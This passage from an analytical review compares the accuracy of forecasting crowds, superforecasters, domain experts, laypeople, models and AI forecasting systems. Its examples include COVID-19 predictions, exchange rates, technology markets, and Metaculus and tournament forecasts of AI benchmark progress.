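| Team poll, weighted and extremised | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |
| Team poll, simple average | 0.228 | 0.166 |

Selecting better forecasters improved accuracy more than changing how forecasts were collected or combined. The elite crowds' scores were 20% to 23% lower in the first two rows, while the difference between markets and polls was not statistically significant. A simple average of the elite forecasts beat the weighted and extremised forecast of the larger crowd. Two elite teams, with 24 to 28 members between them, scored 0.176 on average, still far better than the simple average of the ordinary forecasters.

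The elite crowds beat the ordinary ones only because they were better at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't. They were no better calibrated. Satopää and colleagues found that individual superforecasters stand out mainly because their forecasts are less noisy. But averaging hundreds of forecasts already removes most of the noise, so an elite crowd probably needs better information to stay ahead.

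These results also complicate Leech and Yagudin's explanation of the gap between the project and the analysts. Among ordinary forecasters, a market did nearly as well as a weighted and extremised poll, so the method of combining forecasts may explain less of the gap than the near tie between the two markets suggests. The winning aggregate may also have done well because it could give a lot of weight to its best members, including the superforecasters.

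The type of market also affects accuracy. In the previous season, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned people either to a market where participants could trade only with each other or to one where an automated trader always offered a price, which helps when few people are active. The market with the automated trader was more accurate, scoring 0.211 compared with 0.245, and the differences were largest on questions that attracted few traders.

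Besides being selected, the elite forecasters had at least one season's practice, while about 62% of the ordinary forecasters had joined that season. The ordinary forecasters weren't a typical lay crowd, since the project required a bachelor's degree and gave everyone about an hour of training. The study shows that some generalists forecast much better than others, but it doesn't show how either group compares with specialists, because neither consisted of domain experts.

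### Experts and the public in April 2020

Forecasting an epidemic takes more specialised knowledge than forecasting most political questions. Forecasters must understand exponential growth, the delay between infection and death, and how many infections never appear in official figures. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public four questions about the rest of 2020. They counted epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and virologists as experts. Almost everyone answered between 7 and 12 April, early in the first wave.

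The table shows the median individual error and the error of the group's median answer, which is calculated from the published figures.

| Question | Outcome | Group | Median answer | Typical individual error | Error of the median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths in 2020 | 75,346 | Experts | 30,000 | 45,346 | 45,346 |
| | | Laypeople | 20,000 | 55,346 | 55,346 |
| UK infections in 2020 | 6.39 million | Experts | 4.00 million | 5.59 million | 2.39 million |
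| | | Laypeople | 0.25 million | 6.24 million | 6.14 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | Experts | 10 | 5.45 | 5.45 |
| | | Laypeople | 50 | 45.45 | 45.45 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | Experts | 9.5 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| | | Laypeople | 40 | 28.2 | 28.2 |

The experts were more accurate than the laypeople on every question, both as individuals and as a group. The laypeople's median was hardly more accurate than a typical layperson's forecast, because so many of them erred in the same direction. They expected far too few deaths and infections and greatly overestimated the share of infected people who would die. The experts also shared a bias on deaths, but their median was much more accurate than a typical expert's forecast on two of the four questions.

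Participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the right answer. Depending on the question, the experts' ranges contained it 36% to 57% of the time and the laypeople's only 8% to 20%. Both groups were overconfident, but the laypeople were much more so. The quarter of laypeople who scored highest on a numeracy test did only slightly better, at 10% to 27%.

Recchia and colleagues then pooled each group's ranges into a single forecast and scored it with a measure that works like absolute error but takes uncertainty into account. The experts beat the most numerate laypeople on all four questions. Their error score was 10% lower for infections and 22% lower for deaths, but 72% and 83% lower for the two fatality rates. Scientists had already made preliminary estimates of the fatality rate, and the researchers suggest that the experts may have known about them. If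 so, the experts had a much smaller lead when they had to predict how the epidemic would develop than when they could recall a published figure.

Four related questions about one epidemic are a small sample, and three of the four outcomes are estimates from later research. The experts volunteered through social media and probably answered without preparation. Still, the gap is too wide for these problems to explain, and other surveys found similar results. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a British survey from March 2020, found healthcare workers more accurate than other people, although both groups badly underestimated what was coming. In Germany, a survey in mid-March asked the public how many people would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year, and the death toll passed the median answer 16 days later.

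### Disease modellers and forecasting platforms

Even infectious disease modellers struggled to make accurate forecasts early in the COVID-19 pandemic. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed modellers 13 times between February and May 2020 and averaged their forecasts with equal weights. In one mid-March survey, 18 modellers predicted how many cases the United States would have reported by 29 March. Their combined forecast gave an 80% chance that the number would be between 10,500 and 81,500. The actual count was 139,061, which was higher than 15 of the 18 had considered plausible, according to Recchia and colleagues.

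By early May, McAndrew and Reich were also collecting forecasts from Metaculus. The expert modellers' median forecast was 256,000 American deaths by the end of the year, and the Metaculus forecast was 197,000. The official count was 379,705, so the experts came closer. Both groups' 80% ranges included the outcome, but the experts' range extended to 1.2 million and Metaculus's only to 460,000.

This is a rare comparison of an aggregate of experts with a platform crowd, but it covers only one question. Recchia and colleagues also cite a report that Metaculus users outperformed infectious disease modellers on several other COVID-19 forecasts. They conclude that their findings about the public should not be applied to people who practise forecasting and get regular feedback.

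In *Chimeric forecasting*, McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022) used monthly surveys to collect forecasts of American cases and deaths from January to June 2021. They invited all users of Metaculus and Good Judgment Open and asked 16 specialists to take part through Metaculus. The project aimed to combine human forecasts with computer models, so it is better evidence on how people compare with models than on how experts compare with crowds. According to a summary in a later British study, the combined human forecast did about as well as the combined models on cases and worse on deaths. All six surveys took place while the epidemic was shrinking, which may have made this an unusual test.

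### Human judgment against epidemic models

Models are another way to use expertise. Specialists describe how a disease spreads, or find patterns in past data, and a computer works out the consequences. Research teams often average the forecasts of several models into an "ensemble" for the same reason that one averages people's forecasts.

*Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) tested an average of human forecasts against an ensemble that contained about five models on average. From October 2020 to March 2021, volunteers predicted weekly cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead. The researchers used the weighted interval score, where lower is better. It penalises forecasts that are far from the truth and ranges that are too wide or miss the outcome.

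Two weeks ahead, the human forecast's error score (lower is better) was 11% lower than the model ensemble's on cases but 26% higher on deaths. Bosse and colleagues suggest that people can use news that is hard to model. When cases in Germany peaked in November, for example, the human forecast adjusted fastest, perhaps because the forecasters knew about the partial lockdown and new testing rules. Deaths depend more on past infections, so a model that calculates the delay between infection and death has an advantage.

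A typical crowd forecast in this study combined the answers of only six people. Most of the 32 participants dropped out after one attempt, and 17 described themselves as experts in forecasting or epidemiology. The group was also badly overconfident about cases, as its 90% ranges for two weeks ahead contained the outcome only 55% of the time.

A follow-up in Britain had more participants and a less clear result. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024), in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, ran a 13-week public contest with 90 participants in the summer of 2021. Two weeks ahead, the combined human forecast was 5% worse than the model ensemble on cases and 6% worse on deaths. When the researchers took logarithms of all the numbers before scoring, the human forecast was 9% better on cases and 3% better on deaths. The weeks with the highest numbers dominate the ordinary score, while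 the logarithmic score treats a forecast of half the true number much like a forecast of double it.

This study also combined forecasts separately for the 21 people who said they had relevant professional experience and for everyone else. The table shows how much less accurate each group's combined forecasts were, two weeks ahead, than those of the two groups together.

| Target | Score | Experts | Non-experts |
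|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Ordinary | 6% worse | 7% worse |
| Cases | Logarithmic | 8% worse | 14% worse |
| Deaths | Ordinary | 3% worse | 14% worse |
| Deaths | Logarithmic | 29% worse | 6% worse |

The experts did better on three of the four measures, mostly by small margins, even though their median combined fewer forecasts (typically 8 a week, against 10 or 11 for the non-experts). Their 90% ranges for cases were also more reliable, containing the outcome 77% of the time, against 54% for the non-experts. Combining both groups' forecasts gave better results than either group alone on every measure. The data cover only 13 weeks of one wave of infections, so the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. Participants labelled themselves as experts or non-experts. Four of the study's authors took part, and the research team as a whole made 22% of all forecasts.

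The non-experts here did much better relative to experts than the public had in April 2020. They had chosen to enter a forecasting contest, and the website showed them recent case numbers, vaccination rates and a default forecast that repeated the latest figure. They also forecast only a few weeks ahead, and officials regularly published the numbers they were predicting. Because they could see roughly where the epidemic stood, they were less likely to make errors as large as the public's about infections and fatality rates.

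Familiarity with a disease may also matter. In *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting* (Farrow, Brooks and colleagues, 2017), combined human forecasts beat computer models for two American flu seasons but did slightly worse than models for an outbreak of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus then new to most of the Americas. The forecasts came from only 7 to 24 people, so this is weak evidence that human judgment depends on having seen something similar before.

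### Health professionals and practised forecasters

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the forecasting company Hypermind ran a much larger contest on infectious disease. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021) reports results from 562 people who answered at least one of 61 questions about 19 diseases between January 2019 and March 2020. In typical questions, participants predicted how many cases a country would report by a certain date or how many American states would have high flu activity.

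Averaging made a large difference. The table covers the 54 questions that opened after Hypermind's forecasters joined, and lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Brier score | Individuals who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for every possible answer | 0.465 | – |
| Average individual | 0.466 | – |
| Simple average of everyone | 0.331 | 6 |
| Average of the most recent 30% of forecasts | 0.276 | 3 |
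| Weighted and extremised average of recent forecasts | 0.245 | 0 |

The typical participant did no better than someone who spread the probability evenly across the possible outcomes, but the best aggregate forecast beat every individual. The crowd was made up largely of experts, with about 54% of participants working in public health and another 15% in other health-related fields.

The contest also included 132 people with good records in Hypermind's political and business forecasting, only 11 of whom reported a health-related background. They were 23% of the participants but took five of the top ten places. Seven of the top ten had a health background, about the same share as among all participants (69%). The winner was one of the few public health professionals among Hypermind's practised forecasters. Ten people is a small sample, but it suggests that a good forecasting record predicted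 success better than a health background did.

According to Leech and Yagudin, an unpublished extension of this work found that the practised forecasters' aggregate forecasts were about 3% more accurate than the health professionals'. This is close to a tie, which is a good result for people who mostly had no medical training. In 2022, Leech and Yagudin could find no other study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts.

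The contest may have made a tie more likely by letting participants see the crowd's current average after their first forecast on a question and then revise their answer. If the extension used those same forecasts, each group could have benefited from what the other knew, and the practised forecasters might have done worse without hundreds of health professionals on the same site.

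## Open forecasting platforms on finance, technology and AI progress

The disease contest was unusual because practised forecasters and health professionals answered the same questions. Open platforms such as Metaculus cover many technical subjects but seldom recruit a separate group of specialists to compare with their users. Researchers have instead compared the platform crowd's accuracy with a simple baseline on the same questions, or with the platform's own record on other subjects.

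A crowd that beats a baseline has some knowledge or judgment that the baseline lacks. When a crowd loses to the baseline, it is hard to tell without an expert group whether the crowd is badly informed or whether nobody could do better on those questions.

Comparing a platform's scores across subjects is weaker evidence, because some subjects are harder to predict than others. The scores may also be based on forecasts from different times before the questions resolved. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports an average Brier score for the site of 0.092 when each question is scored at resolution, but 0.126 over the whole time the questions were open.

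How forecasts are combined also matters here. Metaculus calculates a "Community Prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, and a "Metaculus Prediction", which gives more weight to users with good records and then moves the result closer to 0% or 100%. The two main studies below tested the Metaculus Prediction, so their results don't show how accurate a simple average would be.

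### Exchange rates

Currency forecasting takes some specialised knowledge, but it is so difficult that this knowledge may help little. If traders could easily see that a currency was about to fall, they would sell it and the price would fall immediately. Lehmann (2023), in *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform*, compared Metaculus forecasts with a random walk, a version of the no-change forecast.

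From June to December 2022, 61 people made 2,453 forecasts on 17 questions, each about whether a particular currency would lose at least 15% of its value against the dollar that year. They could expect to earn less than $10 each on average. Lehmann calls them amateurs, although he had no information about their backgrounds. He added two questions, one from 2016 and one from 2022, about whether the British pound would fall to one dollar.

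To get the random walk's forecast for a given day, Lehmann measured how much the currency had fluctuated up to then. He then simulated 10,000 possible paths from that day's rate to the end of the year, using random daily changes of the usual size. The forecast was the share of paths that crossed the threshold, and it required only information that was public at the time.

Forecasts of whether a currency will cross a threshold depend heavily on its volatility. The chance that a random walk crosses a threshold at some point is about twice the chance that it ends up beyond it. Suppose a currency must fall another 15% within 126 trading days to cross the threshold. If its daily changes have a standard deviation of 0.5%, the change over the period has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √126 = 5.6%, and the chance of crossing is below 1%. If the daily standard deviation is 1%, the chance is about 18%.

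On the 13 questions Lehmann used for the comparison, the random walk was slightly more accurate than the crowd, and both did much better than always forecasting 50%. The crowd was clearly more accurate on only one currency, the Polish zloty. The crowd's forecasts were usually closer to 50% than the random walk's and reacted more slowly to price movements. When the crowd's forecast was 50%, the random walk's was about 41% on average. Combining the two forecasts with a standard method did not beat the random walk either, so the crowd may have known little that recent prices didn't show.

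The test favoured low forecasts because only one of the 13 events, the fall of the Russian rouble, happened. Forecasting 0% for every event would have given a Brier score of 0.077. The random walk gave some currencies almost no chance of a 15% fall, and Lehmann doubts that such low probabilities would be accurate over a longer period. The questions all used the dollar as the reference currency, so a change in American interest rates could move many of the currencies together. The 13 questions therefore amount to fewer than 13 independent tests.

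Lehmann suggests that many of the forecasters didn't know how hard it is to beat a random walk. An economist who knew this could have matched the random walk by copying its forecasts. It is less clear whether experts have any further advantage. Lehmann cites one study in which experts beat amateurs at short-term exchange-rate forecasts and another that found the opposite.

Human judgment is more useful where the baseline doesn't work. Five of the currencies did not float freely, so their past fluctuations revealed little about the risk of a sudden devaluation. Two of these, the Argentine peso and the Egyptian pound, lost at least 15%. The crowd's Brier score on the five was well below 0.25, which suggests some insight, but five questions are too few to be sure.

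### SciCast, a market for science and technology

Exchange rates have an unusually good baseline because daily prices go back years, but most new technologies have no such record. IARPA, the agency behind the geopolitical tournament, funded SciCast, a prediction market on new technologies, from June 2013 to June 2015. Its questions included what Google Glass would cost when it went on sale to the public and when someone would demonstrate a working graphene-based nano-antenna.

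Participants in SciCast traded with points. According to George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts science and technology events and innovations* (2014), people who predicted accurately rose on a leaderboard and received more points, which they could use to influence later forecasts. The university ran the market and worked with professional bodies such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science. SciCast linked related questions, so a trade on one could change the probabilities of others.

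*Crowdsourcing Bayes Nets with Prediction Markets* (Twardy, 2018) describes a prediction market in which about 10,000 participants made 130,000 forecasts over 540 days. On 619 completed questions, the market had an average error of 0.3, where 0 is perfect and a coin toss scores 0.5. With cash prizes, the error was 0.1.

These figures are hard to interpret because Twardy doesn't name the scale. A forecaster who always says 50% on yes/no questions would score 0.5 both on absolute error and on the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. A score of 0.3 could therefore mean that the market gave the actual outcome a 70% chance on average, or it could be a Brier score equivalent to 0.15 on the scale from 0 to 1. Twardy also doesn't say whether the questions with prizes were as hard as the others, so the prizes may not have caused the whole improvement.

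A coin toss is a weak baseline for technology questions because many of them ask whether something new will happen by a deadline, and a forecaster could often beat 50% just by assuming that projects run late. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* makes the stronger claim that independent testing found SciCast up to 40% more accurate than existing benchmarks. But IARPA does not identify the benchmarks, and "up to" implies that other comparisons were less favourable. Going from a coin toss's score of 0.5 to 0.3 is also a 40% improvement, so the benchmark could have been a coin toss, though the match may be a coincidence.

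IARPA describes SciCast's participants as scientists and engineers, and it encouraged them to choose questions that matched their expertise. The market was therefore closer to a crowd of domain experts than to a lay crowd, so its success would not show that laypeople can forecast technology. No separate expert group answered the same questions.

IARPA used a market on the grounds that averaging opinions dilutes the best-informed ones, while a market gives accurate users more influence. But in the Good Judgment Project, team polls did at least as well as markets when the organisers weighted the forecasts and extremised them (moved them closer to 0% or 100%).

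### Laypeople and experts on wind turbines

*Crowd versus Experts Forecasting Technologies* (Djordjevski, 2021), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared laypeople with experts on which of two wind turbine designs would become the industry standard. The designs were a turbine with a gearbox and one whose rotor drives the generator directly. Experts had already made their prediction by weighting the factors that decide contests between designs, then grading each design on every factor.

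Djordjevski turned the experts' interview into an online survey on Mechanical Turk. Two hundred people completed it, and 137 remained after screening. He put them into random groups of 5 to 40 and measured how close each group's results came to the experts'. The crowd's performance score was two-thirds lower than the experts', but individuals and groups reached a similar overall prediction.

This measures agreement with experts rather than accuracy, because nobody yet knew which design would win. If the experts are wrong, the groups that agreed with them least may have been the most accurate. There were only two designs, so a group picking at random would agree with the experts half the time.

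Most of the survey answers were inconsistent, and Djordjevski had to correct them before using them. More diverse groups did not come significantly closer to the experts. Groups of about 10 to 15 seemed to do best on one of the two designs, but two statistical tests gave conflicting results on the effect of group size. The thesis covers only one contest, so it can't show how laypeople and experts compare on technology in general.

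### Metaculus's AI Progress Tournament

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to score because many of the quantities they predict become known within a few years. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus. The forecasting periods ranged from six months to more than six years, and accurate forecasters could win money. Most questions were about the level a quantity would reach, unlike Metaculus's better-known forecasts of when general AI will arrive.

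*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 tournament questions that had clearly resolved by June 2023, using the last Metaculus Prediction before each question closed to new forecasts. Nearly all the outcomes came before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the results describe how people forecast an earlier period of AI progress.

Prieto first tested for bias. For each question, he found where the true value fell within the range of values that the crowd had considered possible. An unbiased crowd should see as many outcomes in the lowest tenth of its forecast distribution as in the highest tenth or any other. Across all 69 questions, he found no evidence of bias. The separate categories gave a different picture:

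| Category | Example | The crowd's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score by an AI system on a standard test | Too low |
| Computing power | Best performance per dollar of a graphics chip | Too high |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a branch of machine learning | Too high |
| Economic measures | Market value of certain technology companies | Slightly too high, but possibly by chance |

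The errors in different categories cancelled out in the combined figures, so a crowd can look unbiased on AI questions overall while its members share a bias on each kind of question.

One interpretation is that AI systems improved surprisingly quickly on well-defined tests, while investment and public attention grew more slowly than people expected. Prieto sees problems with this view. One measure of computing power used the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations rather than train AI systems. The number of papers published over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. A specialist would be more likely to know these technical details, but no separate group of specialists made the same forecasts.

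The pattern may also be unstable. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus had found weak evidence that the crowd expected faster progress than occurred. Peter Mühlbacher, a research scientist at Metaculus, asked Prieto how likely it was that the same bias would reappear on a new set of benchmark questions. Some of the differences could be due to chance, since the 69 questions were divided into four categories.

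The biggest misses were on computing power, economic measures and AI performance on text and images. Prieto did not think these were near misses, such as those caused by a surprising paper published the day before a question resolved. When the crowd was too optimistic, it was usually far too optimistic. The outcome fell in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution more often than between the 10th percentile and the median.

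### Did the crowd do badly on AI?

The crowd's average log score in the tournament was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus (higher is better). On this version of the log score, a forecaster who spread probability evenly over the whole range of allowed answers would get zero. If the scores use natural logarithms, the crowd typically gave values near the truth about twice as much probability as an even spread would in the tournament, and nearly nine times as much across all resolved numerical questions.

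Prieto concluded that Metaculus had only narrowly beaten chance. About 70% of its forecasts scored above zero, meaning better than an even spread, but Mühlbacher pointed out that even a perfect forecaster can't always beat an even spread. For example, an even spread over the 11 possible sums of two dice gives each about 9%. The correct forecast gives a higher probability only to sums from 5 to 9, so it beats the even spread only when one of those comes up, which happens on about 67% of rolls.

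Mühlbacher also objected to comparing scores at the time questions closed. Many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for Metaculus, where people can often keep forecasting until the answer is nearly known. He suggested averaging each question's score over the whole time it was open, although he expected broadly similar results.

Within the tournament, Prieto found no link between the score and the time from closing to resolution. This weakens Mühlbacher's objection but doesn't refute it, because forecasting one year ahead may be nearly as hard as forecasting two, and both may be much harder than forecasting one week ahead.

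The allowed range also affects the score, which compares the forecast with an even spread over that range. If a question's author doubles the range and nobody puts any probability on the new part, the same forecast scores ln(2) = 0.69 higher, because the even spread now has half the probability density at each point. That increase is almost as large as the tournament's average score. Ranges about four times as wide, relative to the forecasts, would account for the gap between 0.701 and 2.17, so the gap can't measure how much less the crowd knew about AI than about other subjects.

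In a separate analysis, Mühlbacher and Scoblic, both of Metaculus, examined all 152 of the site's resolved AI questions, of which 64 were yes/no questions and 88 asked for a number. They found that the crowd clearly outperformed naive baselines, and argued that an earlier claim of performance "near chance" on yes/no questions relied on a small subset. According to Prieto, however, the crowd did worse on AI than on the site's questions as a whole. Together these analyses suggest that the crowd knew something about AI progress, but that its AI forecasts were less informative than its forecasts on other subjects. None of them shows whether AI specialists would have done better.

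### More forecasters, or better ones?

Prieto also found no link between the accuracy of a question's forecasts and the number of forecasters, which ranged from about 25 to 100.

The theory of averaging predicts this for crowds of that size. In the invented lay crowd with a bias of 10, going from 25 members to 100 lowers the error only from 14.9 to 14.1. A real gain that small would be hard to detect with 69 questions. Popular questions might also be easier or harder than obscure ones, which could hide any effect.

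Who the forecasters are may matter more. In late 2019 and early 2020, Metaculus ran a smaller series of AI questions on a separate part of its site, with a mix of AI safety experts and top Metaculus users as forecasters. They averaged a log score of 1.766 on the 11 numerical questions that had resolved, compared with 0.701 in the later tournament. Prieto found no evidence of bias in their forecasts, and only very weak evidence that they were underconfident on 23 yes/no questions.

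This higher score may reflect the specialists' expertise or general forecasting skill, because the series also selected forecasters with good records and nobody scored the two groups separately. The questions were different too, and with only 11 of them, a few easy questions or generous ranges could have raised the average considerably even if neither expertise nor skill helped.

### Steinhardt's forecasts of AI test scores

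In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI performance on four benchmarks through Hypermind, the company that helped run the disease contest. The best-known benchmarks were MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams ranging from high-school to postgraduate level.

A year later, Steinhardt found that the forecasters had done poorly. He writes in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that they underestimated progress and gave very low probability to scores as high as those AI systems reached. Wider ranges of uncertainty would have reduced their scoring penalty even with the same central forecasts.

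Steinhardt reported that he and the experts he had spoken to also underestimated progress. This evidence is anecdotal, because the experts had not recorded scorable forecasts. But it is a reason to doubt that a lack of technical knowledge caused the Hypermind crowd's error. If specialists also expected slow progress, replacing the crowd with them might have left much of the bias in place.

In July 2022, after the first results, Steinhardt made his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU, with a deadline of 30 June 2023. He then compared his results with those of the forecasters he had commissioned, the Metaculus crowd, and the superforecasters and AI experts from the large existential-risk tournament. This round was better designed than the first because it included recorded forecasts from both generalists and specialists. But Steinhardt already knew how inaccurate the first forecasts were when he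 made his own. Forecasters who answered before those results didn't know this, so a difference in accuracy could come from timing as well as expertise.

### Choosing among AI forecasting systems

Metaculus's contests for AI forecasting systems provide a larger test of whether selecting good forecasters beats adding more of them. AI systems and ten professional forecasters hired by Metaculus answer the same questions on subjects such as business, politics, health and technology. Metaculus combines each side's forecasts into a team forecast and compares the two. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

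Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08 against the professionals. A team of only the top ten scored −0.26, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Such systems now roughly match skilled humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reaches the same conclusion on another benchmark.

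The contest in spring 2026 showed a similar pattern. Metaculus ranked 173 systems by how well they did on questions the professionals had not answered, then tested teams of different sizes on 99 questions that both the systems and the professionals had answered. Using separate questions to choose the teams avoids the bias of picking a winner after seeing the scores. The best system scored −4.51 on its own, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Beyond ten members, accuracy fell as the team grew, then levelled off at about 50 members.

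Averaging also seems to have helped the AI systems more than the professionals. In the spring contest, nine of the ten professionals each outscored every AI system. But when Metaculus compared the combined forecasts, the team of the top ten AI systems scored −1.25 against the professionals, close enough to zero that chance could explain the professionals' lead.

These results agree with the Good Judgment Project's and with the theory of select crowds. But AI systems are not a close substitute for a human crowd. Metaculus ran 62 of the 173 systems in the spring contest and gave them nearly the same instructions. Systems this similar probably make many of the same mistakes, so adding more of them may help less than adding people who think independently.

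## Superforecasters and specialists on the same AI questions

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast dangers to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Many questions were about 2050 or 2100, but some covered only the next two or three years and now have answers. These can be used to compare how accurately skilled generalists and specialists forecast the same measures of AI progress, a comparison that platforms like Metaculus have seldom provided.

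### How the tournament worked

The experts mostly worked on the relevant risks at universities, research laboratories or think tanks, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts to weigh the benefits of research against its dangers. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But her table includes forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so she probably swapped the two numbers.

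Superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions online in separate superforecaster and expert groups. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. Each team also summarised its members' arguments.

Participants could win prizes for well-argued explanations and for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030. Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* asks whether this biases superforecasters towards low estimates. For questions about later years, the organisers instead used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted the forecasts of the other superforecasters and experts, and scored higher for closer predictions.

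Reciprocal scoring rewards participants for predicting what other people think, which may have little to do with predicting what will happen. If most participants share a bias, the highest scores go to those who anticipate it. The superforecasters scored higher than the experts, but Hadshar reports that this was because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another, so they may have known each other's views.

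Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that superforecasters and AI experts did little to change each other's views in four months of debate. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. For extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. Nobody will be able to score these forecasts for decades, so the organisers hoped that the short-term questions would help show whose long-term views to trust.

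The two groups talked to each other, so their final forecasts were not fully independent. A superforecaster may have learned useful facts about AI from an expert on the same team. These discussions probably narrowed the gap less than in the disease contest, where participants could see and copy the crowd's average.

### Scores on the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They were about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field had been almost equally accurate.

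The most accurate group of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, which is the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile on a normal distribution. This gap was not statistically significant, but with two groups of about 85 people, a gap would have to exceed roughly 0.3 standard deviations to be significant. A small difference in skill between superforecasters and experts could therefore have gone undetected.

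The institute found much larger differences elsewhere. The percentile for the combined forecast is calculated from its standard deviations.

| Forecast | Accuracy compared with the median participant | Equivalent percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Educated members of the public, individually | 1.82 standard deviations lower | 3rd |
| Median participant | – | 50th |
| Median of the participants' forecasts | About 1 standard deviation higher | 84th |

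Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by more than five times the largest gap between groups. Combining several people's answers therefore improves a forecast on these subjects much more than choosing carefully between one superforecaster and one specialist. But the improvement is a figure for participants in general, so it doesn't show whether the experts' median would beat the superforecasters' median.

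The public did far worse than either group. This again compares individuals, so it doesn't directly show how an averaged lay crowd would do. If taking the median had also improved the public's accuracy by one standard deviation, it would still have been about 0.8 standard deviations below that of a typical individual participant. Laypeople's errors may be noisier than experts', in which case averaging would help them more. Tournament participants also had months to study and discuss the questions, so not all of the gap reflects what they knew beforehand.

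Individual participants did not beat a no-change forecast or trend extrapolation. There was weak evidence that their median forecast beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Simple rules tend to do well on both kinds of question, although a no-change forecast must have done very badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose even faster than participants expected.

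### What the two groups expected from AI

Four of the results concerned how well AI systems would do on tests. Two were scores on MATH and MMLU, benchmarks on which Steinhardt's forecasters had also underestimated progress. The third was a score on QuALITY, which tests whether a system can answer questions about long texts. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

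| Outcome | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave all four outcomes higher probabilities than the superforecasters did, but both groups put each one below 50%. If we treat the outcomes as four yes/no events that happened, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both are much worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. The choice of outcomes exaggerates how badly both groups did, because all four are cases of fast progress, so forecasters get no credit for doubting things that did not happen.

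The Olympiad result also depended partly on luck. Systems from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that those five were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. If one more problem had been as hard as the sixth, both systems would probably have missed gold.

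In that case the question would still have been open in September 2025, and nobody would have earned credit for doubting an early gold medal. The three benchmark questions didn't have this problem because their dates were fixed.

### Did the experts know more about AI?

The experts' forecasts look much like the superforecasters' forecasts shifted upwards, so the experts' better results in the table may not show that expertise helped. The experts' odds for each outcome were between 2.7 and 4.3 times the superforecasters' odds. Multiplying the superforecasters' odds by 3.4 turns their four probabilities into 26%, 21%, 46% and 7%, close to the experts' 21%, 25%, 44% and 9%.

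The groups therefore largely agreed about which outcomes were more likely but disagreed about how fast AI would improve overall. An expert could have made these forecasts without special knowledge of MATH or the Olympiad, just by expecting larger models and better training to raise scores on every test.

This also means that the experts' four wins are weak evidence. The experts gave the outcomes 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the probabilities that the superforecasters gave. If the outcomes were four independent tests, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But if one unexpectedly fast advance in AI systems lifted all four results, the evidence is closer to a single test, or about 3 to 1.

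Climate technology provides a useful check, because there progress was slower than participants expected. The forecasts in this table are medians for 2024.

| Measure | Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
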